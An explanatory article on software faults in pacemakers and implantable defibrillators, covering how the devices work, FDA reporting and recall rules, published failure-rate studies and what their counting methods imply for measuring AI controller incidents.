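# Software failures in pacemakers and defibrillators, and what they teach about reporting AI incidents

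## How does software run a pacemaker or defibrillator, and who records its failures?

A pacemaker is a small implanted computer that senses the heartbeat and sends electrical pulses when the heart is too slow. An implantable defibrillator, or ICD, detects dangerous fast rhythms and stops them with rapid pacing or a shock. A doctor chooses the settings in advance, and after that nobody approves each pulse or shock. Both devices occasionally fail, sometimes because of their software. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates them, and its *MDR Data Files* include reports on medical devices from as early as 1984. That record is of interest outside cardiology because AI systems now run equipment and computers with similar independence, but people have been recording their failures for a much shorter time.

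### The parts

According to *Rate-Responsive Cardiac Pacing*, a typical pacemaker consists of a pulse generator and one to three leads. The leads are insulated wires that carry the heart's electrical signal to the generator and carry pulses back. The generator is a sealed case containing a battery and a microprocessor, and the software stored in it is called firmware. Doctors can adjust the device to the patient using hundreds of programmable options, according to Burkhardt and Wilkoff (2005) in *Malfunctions in implantable cardiac devices*.

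A pacemaker's processor becomes unpredictable when the battery falls below a certain voltage. The pacemaker specification used as an example in *Analyzing Behavioural Scenarios over Tabular Specifications Using Model Checking* (2014) therefore requires the device to enter a special reset state at that point.

Outside the body, a clinic computer called the programmer reads the implant, changes its settings and installs new firmware. Remote monitoring sends data from the implant to the clinic between visits. The FDA notice *Pacemaker Correction* describes a March 2026 repair to Boston Scientific pacemakers. Clinics load new software onto the programmer, which then upgrades the firmware of each affected pacemaker it reads. Patients have to come to the clinic for this upgrade.

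### One cycle of a pacemaker

The core of a pacemaker is a timer. If a doctor sets the minimum heart rate at 60 beats a minute, the timer runs for 1,000 milliseconds. Each natural beat or pulse from the device restarts it. For a short period afterwards, the device ignores incoming signals so that it does not count the tail of one beat as a new one. If it then senses a natural beat before the timer runs out, it withholds its pulse; otherwise, it sends one.

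A dual-chamber pacemaker does this for an upper chamber of the heart (the atrium) and a lower one (the ventricle). It splits the cycle into two intervals, one from the atrial beat to the ventricular beat and one from the ventricular beat to the next atrial beat (*Show, Don't Tell*, 2024). A natural beat in the right chamber ends the current interval early and begins the next. The device must never pace faster than a set upper rate. The first battery-powered pacemaker was much simpler and timed its beats with a metronome circuit.

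Boston Scientific released the specification of one of its older pacemakers in 2007 so that computer scientists could practise proving such software correct. One of the resulting papers, *End to End Verification and Validation with SPIN* (2013), concentrates on timing because a pulse that does not come when it should can kill the patient.

### One cycle of a defibrillator

A defibrillator's task is harder because it must distinguish a deadly fast rhythm from a harmless one within seconds. Zanker, Schuster and colleagues (2016) describe their company's method in detail in *Tachycardia detection in ICDs by Boston Scientific*. Other makers use different numbers and sometimes use the same terms for different things.

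The device measures the interval between each ventricular beat and the next, and labels the interval fast or slow against a threshold. In the simplest factory setting, the threshold is 200 beats a minute, so any interval under 300 milliseconds is fast. Three fast intervals in a row put the device on alert. When eight of the last ten are fast, it declares an episode and starts a timer, called the duration, which a doctor can set to anything from about a second to a minute. The episode continues as long as at least six of the last ten intervals are fast. If the count falls below six, the timer resets to zero.

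If the doctor has switched on rhythm classification and the latest beat is still fast when the duration runs out, the device classifies the rhythm. It can check how suddenly the fast rate began, because exercise speeds the heart up gradually while a dangerous rhythm tends to begin abruptly. It can also check whether the ventricles are beating regularly, because they usually beat irregularly during atrial fibrillation, a common disorder of the upper chambers that a shock from this device is not meant to treat. A third test compares the shape of the electrical signal with a stored template of the patient's normal beat. If the ventricles are beating faster than the atria, the device treats the rhythm whatever the other tests show. A doctor can also set a further timer so that, if the rate is still high when it expires, the device delivers treatment it had been withholding.

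Treatment may begin with a burst of pacing slightly faster than the arrhythmia, which often ends it painlessly. Before delivering a shock, the device must charge its capacitors, which takes seconds, and the rhythm may change in that time. Some devices pace while charging. The device described in *A Single Shock During An Episode Of Ventricular Tachycardia* delivers a burst of eight pulses, then examines the next five beats to see whether the arrhythmia has gone. Doctors can also program a shock as "committed", which means the device delivers it after charging without checking the rhythm again.

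### Acting wrongly and failing to act

Either kind of device can sense too little or too much. A pacemaker that does not sense natural beats will send pulses at random moments. *Temporary pacing following cardiac surgery*, a guide to the external pacemakers that surgical teams use for a few days, warns that such a pulse can land while the ventricle is recovering from a beat and set off ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that stops the heart from pumping. If a pacemaker senses too much and mistakes a twitching chest muscle for a heartbeat, it restarts its timer and withholds a pulse that the patient needed.

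A defibrillator can err by giving a needless shock or by failing to give a needed one. *Inappropriate ICD Shocks* describes a 62-year-old man whose device counted 12 fast beats in a row and began to charge. The fast rhythm stopped by itself during the charge, but the device still gave him a 36-joule shock. His doctors found nothing wrong with the device or the lead. Burkhardt and Wilkoff recount a well-known case of a missing shock. An internal short circuit could stop a Guidant model, the Ventak Prizm 2 DR, from delivering its shock, and a young man died when his device failed in this way.

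No setting prevents both unneeded treatment and missed dangerous rhythms, because reducing one error tends to increase the other. *Posicionamento sobre Diagnóstico e Tratamento da Tempestade Elétrica* (2026), a clinical statement in Portuguese, explains that a low detection rate can bring shocks during an ordinary racing pulse, while a very high one leaves slower but still dangerous rhythms untreated. Doctors have moved toward settings that make devices slower to intervene. Zanker and colleagues report that in MADIT-RIT, a randomised trial that Boston Scientific funded, a higher threshold or a longer wait led to fewer unneeded treatments than conventional settings. A device can therefore treat a patient wrongly while its software does exactly what its designers and the patient's doctor specified, and the terms used to count failures have to allow for such cases.

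### Fault, failure, malfunction, recall

A fault is a defect, such as a wrong condition in the code or a wire that can short. A failure occurs when the device does not do what it should, whatever the cause. US regulations (eCFR) similarly define device failure as a device not performing or functioning as intended. Thousands of devices may carry the same fault for years, and only a few may ever fail.

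A failure counts as a confirmed malfunction only after someone has removed the device and returned it, and the maker has found it defective. The 62-year-old's shock would not qualify, nor would the failure of a device buried with its owner. Burkhardt and Wilkoff complained in 2005 that no guideline or system existed for testing and returning devices after a patient's death.

An adverse event report notifies the regulator of a death, serious injury or malfunction that may involve a device. The person or organization filing it does not have to establish the cause first, and under the regulations a report is not an admission that the device was to blame.

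The word "recall" misleads most people who meet it for the first time. According to the FDA's *What is a Medical Device Recall?*, a company can respond to a defective or risky device with a removal, which takes the product away, or with a correction, which deals with the problem where the product is. The FDA calls both a recall. A correction can be a letter to doctors, a changed setting or new firmware, and for implants it usually makes more sense than surgery. Burkhardt and Wilkoff put the risk of a replacement operation at 1% or more, and they thought that the more than 13,000 replacements after Medtronic's battery recall of February 2005 had almost certainly caused more complications than the defect would have. (Both had worked as consultants for the manufacturers, but the arithmetic does not depend on that.)

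The FDA sorts recalls into three classes by risk:

- Class I: there is a reasonable chance that the product will cause serious health problems or death.
- Class II: the product may cause a temporary or reversible health problem, or there is a slight chance of serious harm.
- Class III: the product is not likely to cause any health problem or injury.

A recall's class indicates how dangerous the problem is, not how to fix it. The March 2026 correction of Boston Scientific's pacemakers is in the most serious class, but the FDA told doctors to update the devices and leave them in place.

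### Who has to report, and how fast

The FDA gets most of its information about failures from manufacturers, which have the broadest reporting duties. The table lists the deadlines from the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* and the eCFR's *Reports of corrections and removals*.

| Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it happened again | FDA | 30 calendar days |
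| Manufacturer | Event that needs action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial public harm, or that the FDA has designated | FDA | 5 working days |
| Manufacturer | Correction or removal to reduce a health risk | FDA | 10 working days after starting it |
| Hospital | Death | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
| Hospital | Serious injury | Manufacturer (FDA if the maker is unknown) | 10 working days |
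| Hospital | Yearly summary of deaths and serious injuries | FDA | 1 January |

For deaths, injuries and malfunctions, the reporting deadline runs from when the manufacturer or hospital becomes aware of the event, so a failure that nobody notices triggers no deadline. A manufacturer that learns of an event from any source must also investigate it and evaluate its cause, under the eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*.

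Hospitals do not have to report a malfunction that hurt nobody, though they may choose to, and the hospital rules do not cover a doctor's private office. This leaves a gap where people are most likely to see a device malfunction. Burkhardt and Wilkoff, both cardiologists, called physicians historically the weakest link in the chain of reporting.

### Four records and what they count

Each entry in the FDA's recall database covers a correction or removal, which may involve a handful of devices or a whole product line. The FDA adds the entry when the company begins the action and updates it after classifying the recall and again when the recall ends. The company's report to the FDA must include the number of devices affected, so for recalls, at least, the size of the group at risk is on record.

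MAUDE, the FDA's public database of adverse event reports, has one record per report, not per event. If a hospital, a distributor, the manufacturer and a volunteer all report the same event, the FDA stores four records. The agency receives more than two million reports a year on devices of all kinds, and most concern malfunctions. Each record can carry codes for the type of problem, and openFDA, the agency's data service, lists "Computer Software Problem" and "Over-Sensing" as separate codes. A search for software problems alone can therefore miss a case where faulty code made a pacemaker sense too much.

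The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns against using the reports to calculate or compare rates, partly because they do not show how many devices are in use. The reports also vary in quality. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes a study that found nearly 12,000 events missing from the count because summary reports were filled out incorrectly. The FDA planned to fold MAUDE into a new system, AEMS, by the end of May 2026, but The Capitol Forum was still using MAUDE in July (*Capitol Forum Analysis of June MAUDE Data*, 2026).

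Manufacturers publish product performance reports, which list each model's confirmed malfunctions and the number of devices sold or implanted. These reports are the easiest place to find a malfunction rate. But the manufacturer itself decides whether a device was defective, and it can examine only the devices that are returned.

Independent registries are kept by hospitals, medical societies or health services, which record each patient's implants and replacements as they happen, whether or not anything has gone wrong. A good registry therefore shows how many people have a given device and for how long. It often has less information about why a device failed, because the people who enter the data do not open the device.

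### Base rates and exposure

A base rate is how often an event happens in a defined population over a defined amount of use, called the exposure. A count of failures means very little unless the exposure is also known.

At the time of the recall, Guidant knew of 28 malfunctions among 26,000 Ventak Prizm 2 DR devices, or 0.11% (about one device in 930). This percentage doesn't account for how long the devices had been in use. If they had been in patients for two years on average (a number chosen only for illustration), the exposure would be 52,000 device-years and the rate about 0.5 malfunctions per 1,000 device-years. With an average of four years, the rate would be half that. All of these figures include only the malfunctions that had been discovered.

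Failure rates are harder to calculate for an AI controller, meaning a trained model whose outputs act on equipment, a patient or a computer system without human approval of each action. A pacemaker acts without such approval too, but engineers wrote its rules and can look up why it withheld a pulse. Pacemakers are also easy to count, because each is implanted in one patient on a known date. An AI controller may run as thousands of copies at once and change with every update. Its exposure could be measured in miles driven, hours of operation or tasks attempted, and someone has to choose the unit and record the exposure before anyone can calculate a failure rate.

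## How often do pacemakers and defibrillators fail, and how much of it is software?

William Maisel, a cardiologist at Brigham and Women's Hospital, led three studies of how often these devices fail, one published in 2001 and two in 2006. Each used a different source: the FDA's recall notices, the annual reports that manufacturers file with the FDA, and independent registries. The studies cover generators but not leads. None of their data is more recent than 2004, so the rates are out of date, but they show how much a failure rate depends on the denominator. Manufacturers' recent reports give newer rates and count software malfunctions separately.

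### Recalls from 1990 to 2000

*Recalls and safety alerts involving pacemakers and implantable cardioverter-defibrillator generators* (Maisel, Sweeney and colleagues, 2001) collected every recall and safety alert about a pacemaker or ICD generator from the FDA's weekly enforcement reports for January 1990 to December 2000. The 52 "advisories", as the study called both kinds, covered 408,500 pacemakers and 114,645 ICDs.

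The usual summary of the causes, as in the commentary *Pacemakers and Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillator Generators Recalls* (2001), is 67% hardware and 19% firmware. Those are shares of advisories. Software's share is much larger if one counts devices instead:

| Cause | Advisories | Share of advisories | Devices | Share of devices | Devices per advisory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 35 | 67% | 280,641 | 54% | 8,018 |
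| Computer error | 10 | 19% | 216,533 | 41% | 21,653 |
| Other | 7 | 13% | 25,971 | 5% | 3,710 |

The average software advisory covered nearly three times as many devices as the average hardware advisory. This is probably because a bad batch of parts affects only the devices built with it, while a firmware error is in every device running that version.

ICDs came under advisories at a rate of 16.4 per 100 person-years, compared with 6.7 for pacemakers. Each year, an ICD patient had roughly a one in six chance of having a device under a new advisory, and a pacemaker patient had roughly a one in fifteen chance.

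None of this shows how many devices failed. In HealthDay's *Warnings on heart devices on the rise* (2001), the medical director of a leading manufacturer objected that the total could mislead people into thinking every one of those devices was faulty. John DiMarco, who wrote the 2001 commentary, also noted that only a small proportion of recalled devices are defective. That is a fair point about hardware, but with firmware, every device running the affected version has the fault, even if few ever fail.

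### Malfunctions per implant

In *Pacemaker and ICD generator malfunctions* (2006), Maisel's team counted only confirmed malfunctions, using manufacturers' annual reports for 1990 to 2002. During those years, US doctors implanted 2.25 million pacemakers and 415,780 ICDs. The team found 8,834 pacemakers and 8,489 ICDs with confirmed malfunctions.

The simplest rate divides one total by the other:

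- Pacemakers: 8,834 / 2,250,000 = 3.9 malfunctions per 1,000 implants
- ICDs: 8,489 / 415,780 = 20.4 malfunctions per 1,000 implants

These are pooled rates. The team instead divided each year's malfunctions by that year's implants and averaged the annual results, which gave 4.6 for pacemakers and 20.7 for ICDs. This average counts every year equally, however many implants it had. The choice of method matters for pacemakers because their rate fell from 9.0 in 1993 to 1.4 in 2002. Suppose, as a made-up example, that doctors had implanted 100,000 pacemakers in 1993 and 300,000 in 2002. The average of the two annual rates would be 5.2, but the pooled rate would be 3.3 because most of the implants would be from 2002, when the rate was lower.

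Even the ratio of the ICD rate to the pacemaker rate depends on the method. The team put it at 5.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 to 9.1. Dividing the average annual rates gives 4.5, and dividing the pooled rates gives 5.2. The team may have averaged the yearly ratios, which would explain the higher figure.

None of these rates is the chance that a new device will fail. A device that failed in 2001 may have been implanted several years earlier, but the formula divides by the number of implants in 2001. If implants are growing quickly, that number is larger than in the years when the failed devices were implanted, so the rate looks too low. This is a concern for ICDs because the number of patients living with one grew elevenfold between 1990 and 2000. The annual reports offer no way to correct for it because, as Maisel pointed out in BioEd Online's *Pacemaker malfunctions totted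 up*, the FDA's data do not record how long each device had been in place before it malfunctioned.

The team attributed 61 deaths to malfunctions, 30 in pacemaker patients and 31 in ICD patients. That is about one death per 75,000 pacemakers implanted and one per 13,400 ICDs. They counted a death only if somebody witnessed it, the malfunction led to it immediately, and the manufacturer confirmed the malfunction. This excludes anyone who died alone, so 61 is a minimum.

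### Malfunctions per year of use

Registries avoid the denominator problem because they record how many people have a device each year. For *Pacemaker and ICD generator reliability* (2006), Maisel's team screened 1,007 references and found three suitable registries. Together these covered 2.1 million person-years (in practice, device-years) with a pacemaker from 1983 to 2004, and 14,821 with an ICD from 1988 to 2004. The team counted a malfunction when an integral component failed and doctors had to remove the device before its planned replacement. The registries recorded 2,981 such malfunctions in pacemakers and 384 in ICDs.

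| Measure | Pacemakers | ICDs |
|---|---|---|
| Annual reports, pooled, per 1,000 implants | 3.9 | 20.4 |
| Annual reports, average of annual rates, per 1,000 implants | 4.6 | 20.7 |
| Registries, pooled, per 1,000 person-years | 1.4 | 25.9 |
| Registries, average of annual rates, per 1,000 person-years | 1.3 | 26.5 |

ICDs failed about five times as often as pacemakers in the annual reports and about 20 times as often in the registries. Part of the gap arises because the annual reports give failures per implant, while the registries give them per person-year. A pacemaker that works for many years counts as only one implant but adds many person-years, which lowers its failure rate in the registries. ICD use was newer and growing faster, so the average ICD had been implanted for less time and added fewer person-years.

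The 2001 study allows a rough estimate of malfunctions per person-year. Advisories affected 114,645 ICDs, or 16.4 per 100 person-years, which implies that patients had ICDs for about 700,000 person-years between 1990 and 2000. The same calculation gives 6.1 million person-years for pacemakers. Dividing the malfunctions in the annual reports by these figures gives about 1.4 per 1,000 person-years for pacemakers and 12 for ICDs. Both rates are somewhat too high because the malfunction counts cover two more years than the person-year estimates.

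The two independent records agree closely on the failure rate for pacemakers, but the registry rate for ICDs is more than double the rate from the annual reports. The registries may have included an unusual number of bad ICDs, since they covered only about 2% of the exposure estimated above. Or the annual reports may have missed ICDs that failed but that nobody returned, or that the manufacturer examined and did not find defective. The totals alone don't show which explanation is right, so the historical ICD rate is uncertain by at least a factor of two.

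### Were the devices getting worse?

The 2001 study found that advisory rates for both pacemakers and ICDs had risen between 1995 and 2000. BioWorld reported at the time that Medtronic, one of the largest manufacturers, attributed the increase to better diagnostics rather than more failures. The company said its devices now monitored themselves and warned of problems early, so it could alert doctors sooner. Marshall Stanton, a medical director at Medtronic, added that FDA safety alerts had involved just over 101,000 of the company's patients and that the device had been removed in only 0.03% of these cases (about 30).

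Maisel and colleagues had estimated 36,187 replacements across all manufacturers, or about 7% of the devices under advisories. The two figures are hard to compare because Stanton was citing one company's records, while the researchers had projected theirs from what the advisories recommended. The researchers themselves attributed the rise to closer scrutiny by the FDA and more complicated devices, according to HospiMedica's *Growing safety problems of heart device implants*.

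The 2006 studies can test Medtronic's argument because they count malfunctions rather than recalls. The argument holds up fairly well for pacemakers. Advisories became more frequent in the late 1990s, but the malfunction rate in 2002 was less than a sixth of its 1993 peak. More recalls did not mean more failures, whether recalls increased because of better diagnostics or a stricter FDA.

The argument looks weak for ICDs. Malfunctions per 1,000 implants rose from 7.9 in 1996 to 36.4 in 2001. In the registries, which did not depend on manufacturers' annual reports, the rate rose more than fourfold from 1998 to 2002. Better self-monitoring could explain some of this, because doctors may remove a device sooner if it reports a weak battery early. But the registry rate then fell substantially in 2003 and 2004, and diagnostics are unlikely to have suddenly become worse. Some ICDs from the years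 when the rate was rising were probably less reliable.

Maisel suspected that complexity was to blame, because manufacturers had launched smaller ICDs with more elaborate software in the late 1990s and there was more in them that could go wrong. In the registry study, his team was more cautious and called the role of sophistication unknown. A more complex device can also fail more often without its software being at fault. Batteries were the most common cause of failure in the registries. In the annual reports, battery and capacitor problems made up 24% of malfunctions, and other electrical problems made up 27%.

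### Failure rates in recent reports

Manufacturers now publish survival probabilities, which estimate the share of devices that still work after a given time. For each model, they split time into short intervals, estimate the chance that a device survives each interval, and multiply these chances. If a patient dies of a cause unrelated to the device, the device leaves the calculation at that point and doesn't count as a failure. Manufacturers usually publish two versions, one that counts normal battery depletion as a failure and one that counts only malfunctions.

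The table shows the malfunction-only version six years after implantation, for a selection of models in Boston Scientific's *Rhythm Management Product Performance Report* (2026) and Abbott's *Product Performance Report* (2025). The last column converts survival into an average annual rate, to allow comparison with the registry study. For example, 99.7% survival means that 0.3% of devices failed in six years, or about 0.5 per 1,000 device-years. (For the lower survival figures, the conversion takes the logarithm, because failed devices no longer add to the exposure.)

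| Maker and model | Type | Six-year survival | Malfunctions per 1,000 device-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Scientific Accolade DR family, no advisory | Pacemaker | 99.9% | 0.2 |
| Abbott Accent DR | Pacemaker | 99.90% | 0.2 |
| Abbott Assurity MRI, single-chamber | Pacemaker | 98.12% | 3.2 |
| Boston Scientific Resonate DR family | ICD | 99.7% | 0.5 |
| Abbott Fortify Assura DR (CD2357-40Q), no battery advisory | ICD | 99.62% | 0.6 |
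| Abbott Fortify Assura DR (CD2357-40Q), battery advisory | ICD | 82.92% | 31 |
| Boston Scientific Emblem, no advisory | ICD under the skin | 99.2% | 1.3 |
| Boston Scientific Emblem, battery advisory | ICD under the skin | 69.5% | 61 |

The better ICDs now fail at a small fraction of the old registry rate of 26.5, and the better pacemakers fail less often than the old average of 1.3. But failure rates vary too widely for a single average to describe all defibrillators. Two Emblem devices with the same model number can differ almost fiftyfold in their failure rate, depending on whether the battery advisory covers them. The battery problem caused 11,425 of the 11,969 confirmed Emblem malfunctions worldwide.

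The two companies' figures are not strictly comparable. Abbott adjusts its survival estimates for unreported malfunctions by comparing its ordinary records with groups of patients it follows actively. Boston Scientific does not adjust its estimates, because it does not know how large the underreporting is. The Boston Scientific figures used here run to 5 January 2026, and a second edition of its *Product Performance Report* (2026), with data to 14 July, has since appeared.

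The manufacturers' reports also contain clerical mistakes. Abbott's summary of dual-chamber pacemakers prints the survival figures that include battery depletion twice, the second time under the heading for figures that exclude it. The pages for individual models have the right numbers. Medtronic disclosed in its *Product Performance Report* (2023) that a display error had inflated some malfunction counts in earlier issues, but not the survival curves.

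### The smallest plausible software rate

Boston Scientific and Abbott both sort confirmed malfunctions by cause, with software as one category. Adding up their tables gives a first estimate of software's share. The Boston Scientific rows cover all 31 product families in the malfunction tables, including devices that also coordinate the two ventricles. The Abbott rows cover its dual-chamber models in the United States.

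| Devices | Number | Confirmed malfunctions | Software | Software share | Software malfunctions per 100,000 devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Scientific pacemakers | 2,277,000 | 12,344 | 300 | 2.4% | 13 |
| Boston Scientific defibrillators | 1,602,000 | 30,320 | 272 | 0.9% | 17 |
| Abbott pacemakers | 1,248,517 | 4,215 | 170 | 4.0% | 14 |
| Abbott defibrillators | 227,452 | 2,807 | 11 | 0.4% | 5 |

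On this count, software accounts for about 1.5% of confirmed malfunctions and has affected between one device in 20,000 and one in 6,000 so far. If the average device had been in use for four years (again an invented figure), 14 per 100,000 devices would mean roughly 3.5 per 100,000 device-years. Few of these malfunctions compromised the patient's treatment (21 of Boston Scientific's 572 and 7 of Abbott's 181). But the companies do not count every loss of function as compromised treatment. Abbott, for instance, does not count a device that drops into its backup mode as long as critical pacing and shocks remain available.

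The close agreement between the two companies' pacemaker rates may reflect their shared counting rules more than their software. Both companies count only confirmed malfunctions, and a malfunction can be confirmed only if the device is removed. If a clinic fixes a software fault by changing a setting or installing new firmware, the device stays in the patient and the fault is not counted. Boston Scientific's pacemakers were corrected this way in March 2026. Hardware faults can seldom be fixed without removing the device, so the rule excludes software failures much more often than hardware failures, especially when the repair works.

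Other rules can also keep software failures out of the count. If Abbott finds several malfunctions in one device, it records only the one that comes first in a fixed order, and electrical, battery and capacitor problems all come before software. Medtronic describes the analysis of returned devices as a measure of hardware performance, not necessarily of total clinical performance. The laboratory can establish only whether a device stayed within the limits its maker had set. If the designers specified the wrong behaviour and the code carried it out correctly, the device would pass. Many removed devices never reach the laboratory.

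It is also hard to say which malfunctions belong in the software category. Of Boston Scientific's 572, all but 22 are errors or corruption in the device's memory. Some of these may come from bad code, but radiation can also flip a bit in the memory of a device whose code is sound. On the other hand, the company classes 3,397 malfunctions as electrical in which high battery resistance triggered Safety Mode, the reduced setting that its firmware enters after repeated internal errors. The battery was the root cause, but the firmware decided how to respond. Depending on how one treats these groups, software's share of Boston Scientific's confirmed malfunctions could be as low as 0.05% or as high as 9%:

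| What counts as software | Malfunctions | Share of 42,664 | Per 100,000 devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the 22 that are not memory errors | 22 | 0.05% | 0.6 |
| The company's own category | 572 | 1.3% | 15 |
| The company's category plus battery-triggered Safety Mode | 3,969 | 9.3% | 102 |

### The largest plausible software rate

The ICD malfunction rate of 20.7 per 1,000 implants and software's 41% share of recalled devices count different things, so multiplying them to get 8.5 software failures per 1,000 implants would be wrong. The malfunction rate counts devices that failed and were removed, while the recall share counts devices with a known fault, most of which may have worked normally until someone corrected it. Nothing suggests that software's share was the same in both groups.

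The annual reports for 1990 to 2002 set an upper limit on the rate of confirmed software malfunctions. Battery, capacitor and electrical problems accounted for 8,793 of the 17,323 malfunctions, leaving 8,530 others. If all of those had been software failures, the rate would have been 3.2 per 1,000 implants for pacemakers and ICDs combined. The true rate must have been lower, because those 8,530 also include mechanical defects.

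To set an upper limit that includes failures fixed without surgery, we have to start from the number of devices at risk. Between 1990 and 2000, 216,533 devices came under advisories for computer errors, or about 81 for every 1,000 of the 2.67 million devices implanted from 1990 to 2002. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the periods do not match exactly and one device could come under two advisories. It is several hundred times the rate of confirmed software malfunctions in the recent reports, partly because those reports cover later devices.

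More recent recall data do not narrow the range much. MedDeviceGuide (2026), a website on medical device regulation, counted 637 recall events for pacemakers and ICDs in the FDA's databases and found software design listed as the root cause of 69, or 11%. Another 120 were attributed to "device design", which could include some software problems. As in Maisel's first study, these are shares of recalls, not of devices.

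Even one in twelve is an upper limit only for faults that someone found and that led to an advisory. If a fault made a device withhold a needed pulse once in several years, and the patient's doctor blamed the fainting on heart disease, none of these figures would include that fault.

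## What kinds of software faults have led to recalls?

Maisel's first study grouped all software problems under "computer error", which doesn't show what was wrong with the code. Two other studies of FDA recall records give more detail, but they cover all kinds of medical devices, not just implants. The most detailed accounts for pacemakers and ICDs are in the manufacturers' letters to doctors.

### 342 faults from 1983 to 1997

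Wallace and Kuhn (2001), in *Failure Modes in Medical Device Software*, collected 383 software recalls from 1983 to 1997. Radiology equipment made up 30% of them and cardiology devices, including pacemakers, 21%. Wallace and Kuhn worked at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and had only the short descriptions in the FDA's database to go on, with no way of asking the manufacturers for more. For 41 of the recalls, these descriptions were too thin to identify a type of fault. They sorted the other 342 into 13 classes:

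| Class of fault | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 43% | After a power cut, a device came back on in its "off" state and gave the operator false information |
| Calculation | 24% | Programmers entered a constant incorrectly |
| Change impact | 6% | An upgrade brought back a defect from at least two versions earlier |
| Data | 5% | Invalid input made the system fail |
| Requirements | 4% | The specification did not cover exceptional conditions |
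| Omission | 3% | The finished product lacked a vital function |
| Quality assurance | 3% | Nobody repeated the earlier tests after modifying the software |
| Timing | 3% | The device's clock was inaccurate |
| Other | 3% | A typing error in an algorithm made two devices incompatible |
| Initialization | 2% | The program did not store values on its first run that it needed for the next |
| Interface | 2% | The software did not work properly with an external device |
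| Configuration management | 1% | Programmers started from the wrong master copy when revising the software |
| Fault tolerance | 1% | A mistake by the operator made the device act incorrectly |

Many of the logic faults involved functions interacting in ways the developers had not expected. One patient monitor had two cartridge slots, and if the cartridge in the second slot picked up a false signal, the monitor could not sound its alarm below the set levels. Calculation faults were often more ordinary, such as rounding errors or numbers too large for the space the program had reserved for them.

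The logic class is partly a catch-all. If a device misbehaved when two events coincided, the mistake could have been in the code, in the design, or in a specification that didn't cover that case. The recall descriptions seldom identified which, so Wallace and Kuhn usually classified such cases as logic faults. The 4% for requirements is therefore a minimum. *Software Quality Lessons from Medical Device Failure Data* (1999), their earlier report on the same recalls, mentions a widespread belief that most software faults begin in the requirements, but these data can't settle whether that is true. The order of the two largest classes was fairly stable. Logic faults made up between 30% and 60% of the total in every year from 1985 except 1995, and calculation faults usually came second.

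None of these failures caused a death or serious injury, and some were found during final testing or installation. Wallace and Kuhn also had too little information to guess what would have happened if the devices had stayed in use. Their percentages therefore leave out the worst cases, which may involve a different mix of faults. A nurse may notice a wrong number on a screen before anyone acts on it, but nobody gets that chance when a fault changes a dose directly. Faults that act directly on the patient could therefore be much more common among fatal failures than among these recalls.

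### How many conditions does it take?

Wallace and Kuhn also asked how hard it would have been to find these faults before the devices went on sale. For 109 of the 342, the description was detailed enough to show what had to happen for the device to fail.

Often one condition was enough to trigger a failure. One device displayed the wrong kind of message when used with old electrodes, so one test with them would have exposed the fault. Other failures needed two conditions at once, such as a ventilator that could fail if its altitude setting was 0 metres and the total flow was below 2.2 litres a minute. Only three of the 109 failures needed more than two conditions. The most complicated needed four: the patient had taken a demand dose from a pump, 31 days had passed, nobody had changed the pump's clock, and the battery was charged.

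That leaves 106 of 109, or 97% (the paper gives 98%), that testers could have found by trying every pair of settings. Trying every pair takes far fewer tests than trying every combination, because one test covers many pairs. Suppose a device has three switches, A, B and C, each of which can be on or off. There are eight combinations, but these four tests are enough to cover every pair:

| Test | A | B | C |
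|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | off |
| 2 | off | on | on |
| 3 | on | off | on |
| 4 | on | on | off |

For any two switches, the table includes all four on/off combinations. Test 4, for instance, would reveal a fault that needs A on and C off, but no test would reveal one that needs all three switches on.

Testing every pair of settings, instead of every combination, saves rapidly more tests as the number of settings grows. Wallace and Kuhn give the example of a device with 20 inputs, each with 10 possible settings, which makes 10<sup>20</sup> combinations. At a million tests a second, trying them all would take about three million years. But the 20 inputs form only 190 pairs, each with 100 combinations of settings, so there are 19,000 pairs of settings to cover. Each test covers 190 of them, so at least 100 tests are needed. Wallace and Kuhn cite a method that covers them all in 180.

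The 97% is uncertain because the other 233 descriptions were too vague to judge. Many gave the cause only as "software error". Testing every pair would have found just 31% of the 342 faults if all 233 needed three or more conditions, and 99% if none did. The true figure is probably nearer the top of that range, but the vague cases may well have needed more conditions on average, since a manufacturer that struggles to reproduce a failure will also struggle to describe it. Faults with very complicated triggers may also never have led to a recall, because nobody had run into them yet.

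Pairwise testing has practical limits as well. Testers have to know what the device should do in each test, or they will not recognise a failure. They also have to choose the right values to test, because a ventilator tested only at 5 and 10 litres a minute would have passed. The method covers combinations of settings but not the order or exact timing of events.

### 1,210 computer-related recalls from 2006 to 2011

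In *Analysis of Safety-Critical Computer Failures in Medical Devices* (2013), Alemzadeh, Iyer and colleagues studied a later and much larger set of recalls. They began with 13,413 FDA records from 2006 to 2011 and merged those with the same reason for recall, which left 5,294 recalls. They then searched the descriptions for 461 computer-related keywords, read the 4,200 records that matched, and added some that the keywords had missed. They identified 1,210 computer-related recalls, or 23% of the 5,294.

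A recall counts as "computer-related" if a computer-based device failed because of its software, electronics, battery, or input and output parts such as sensors and displays. Software caused 778 of the 1,210 computer-related recalls, or 14.7% of recalls of all kinds, compared with 6% in Wallace and Kuhn's data for 1983 to 1991. The two teams searched differently, but part of the increase is probably real, because far more devices contained software by the later period.

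Alemzadeh and colleagues did not sort the software faults by type of coding error. They sorted all the computer-related recalls by what the device did wrong:

| What went wrong | Recalls | Class I | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation or output error | 335 | 4 | A drug dose calculator could give incorrect values |
| Device did not operate | 269 | 12 | X-ray imaging systems locked up and needed a reset |
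| Display or image error | 168 | 1 | A wireless network problem froze the screen |
| Treatment failed or stopped | 150 | 18 | A defibrillator delivered its shock late or not at all |
| Physical hazard | 91 | 2 | A short circuit made an X-ray table move uncontrollably |
| Alarm or message error | 84 | 4 | A pump stopped while its lights indicated that it was running |

(The descriptions of the other 113 recalls were too vague or did not fit any group.)

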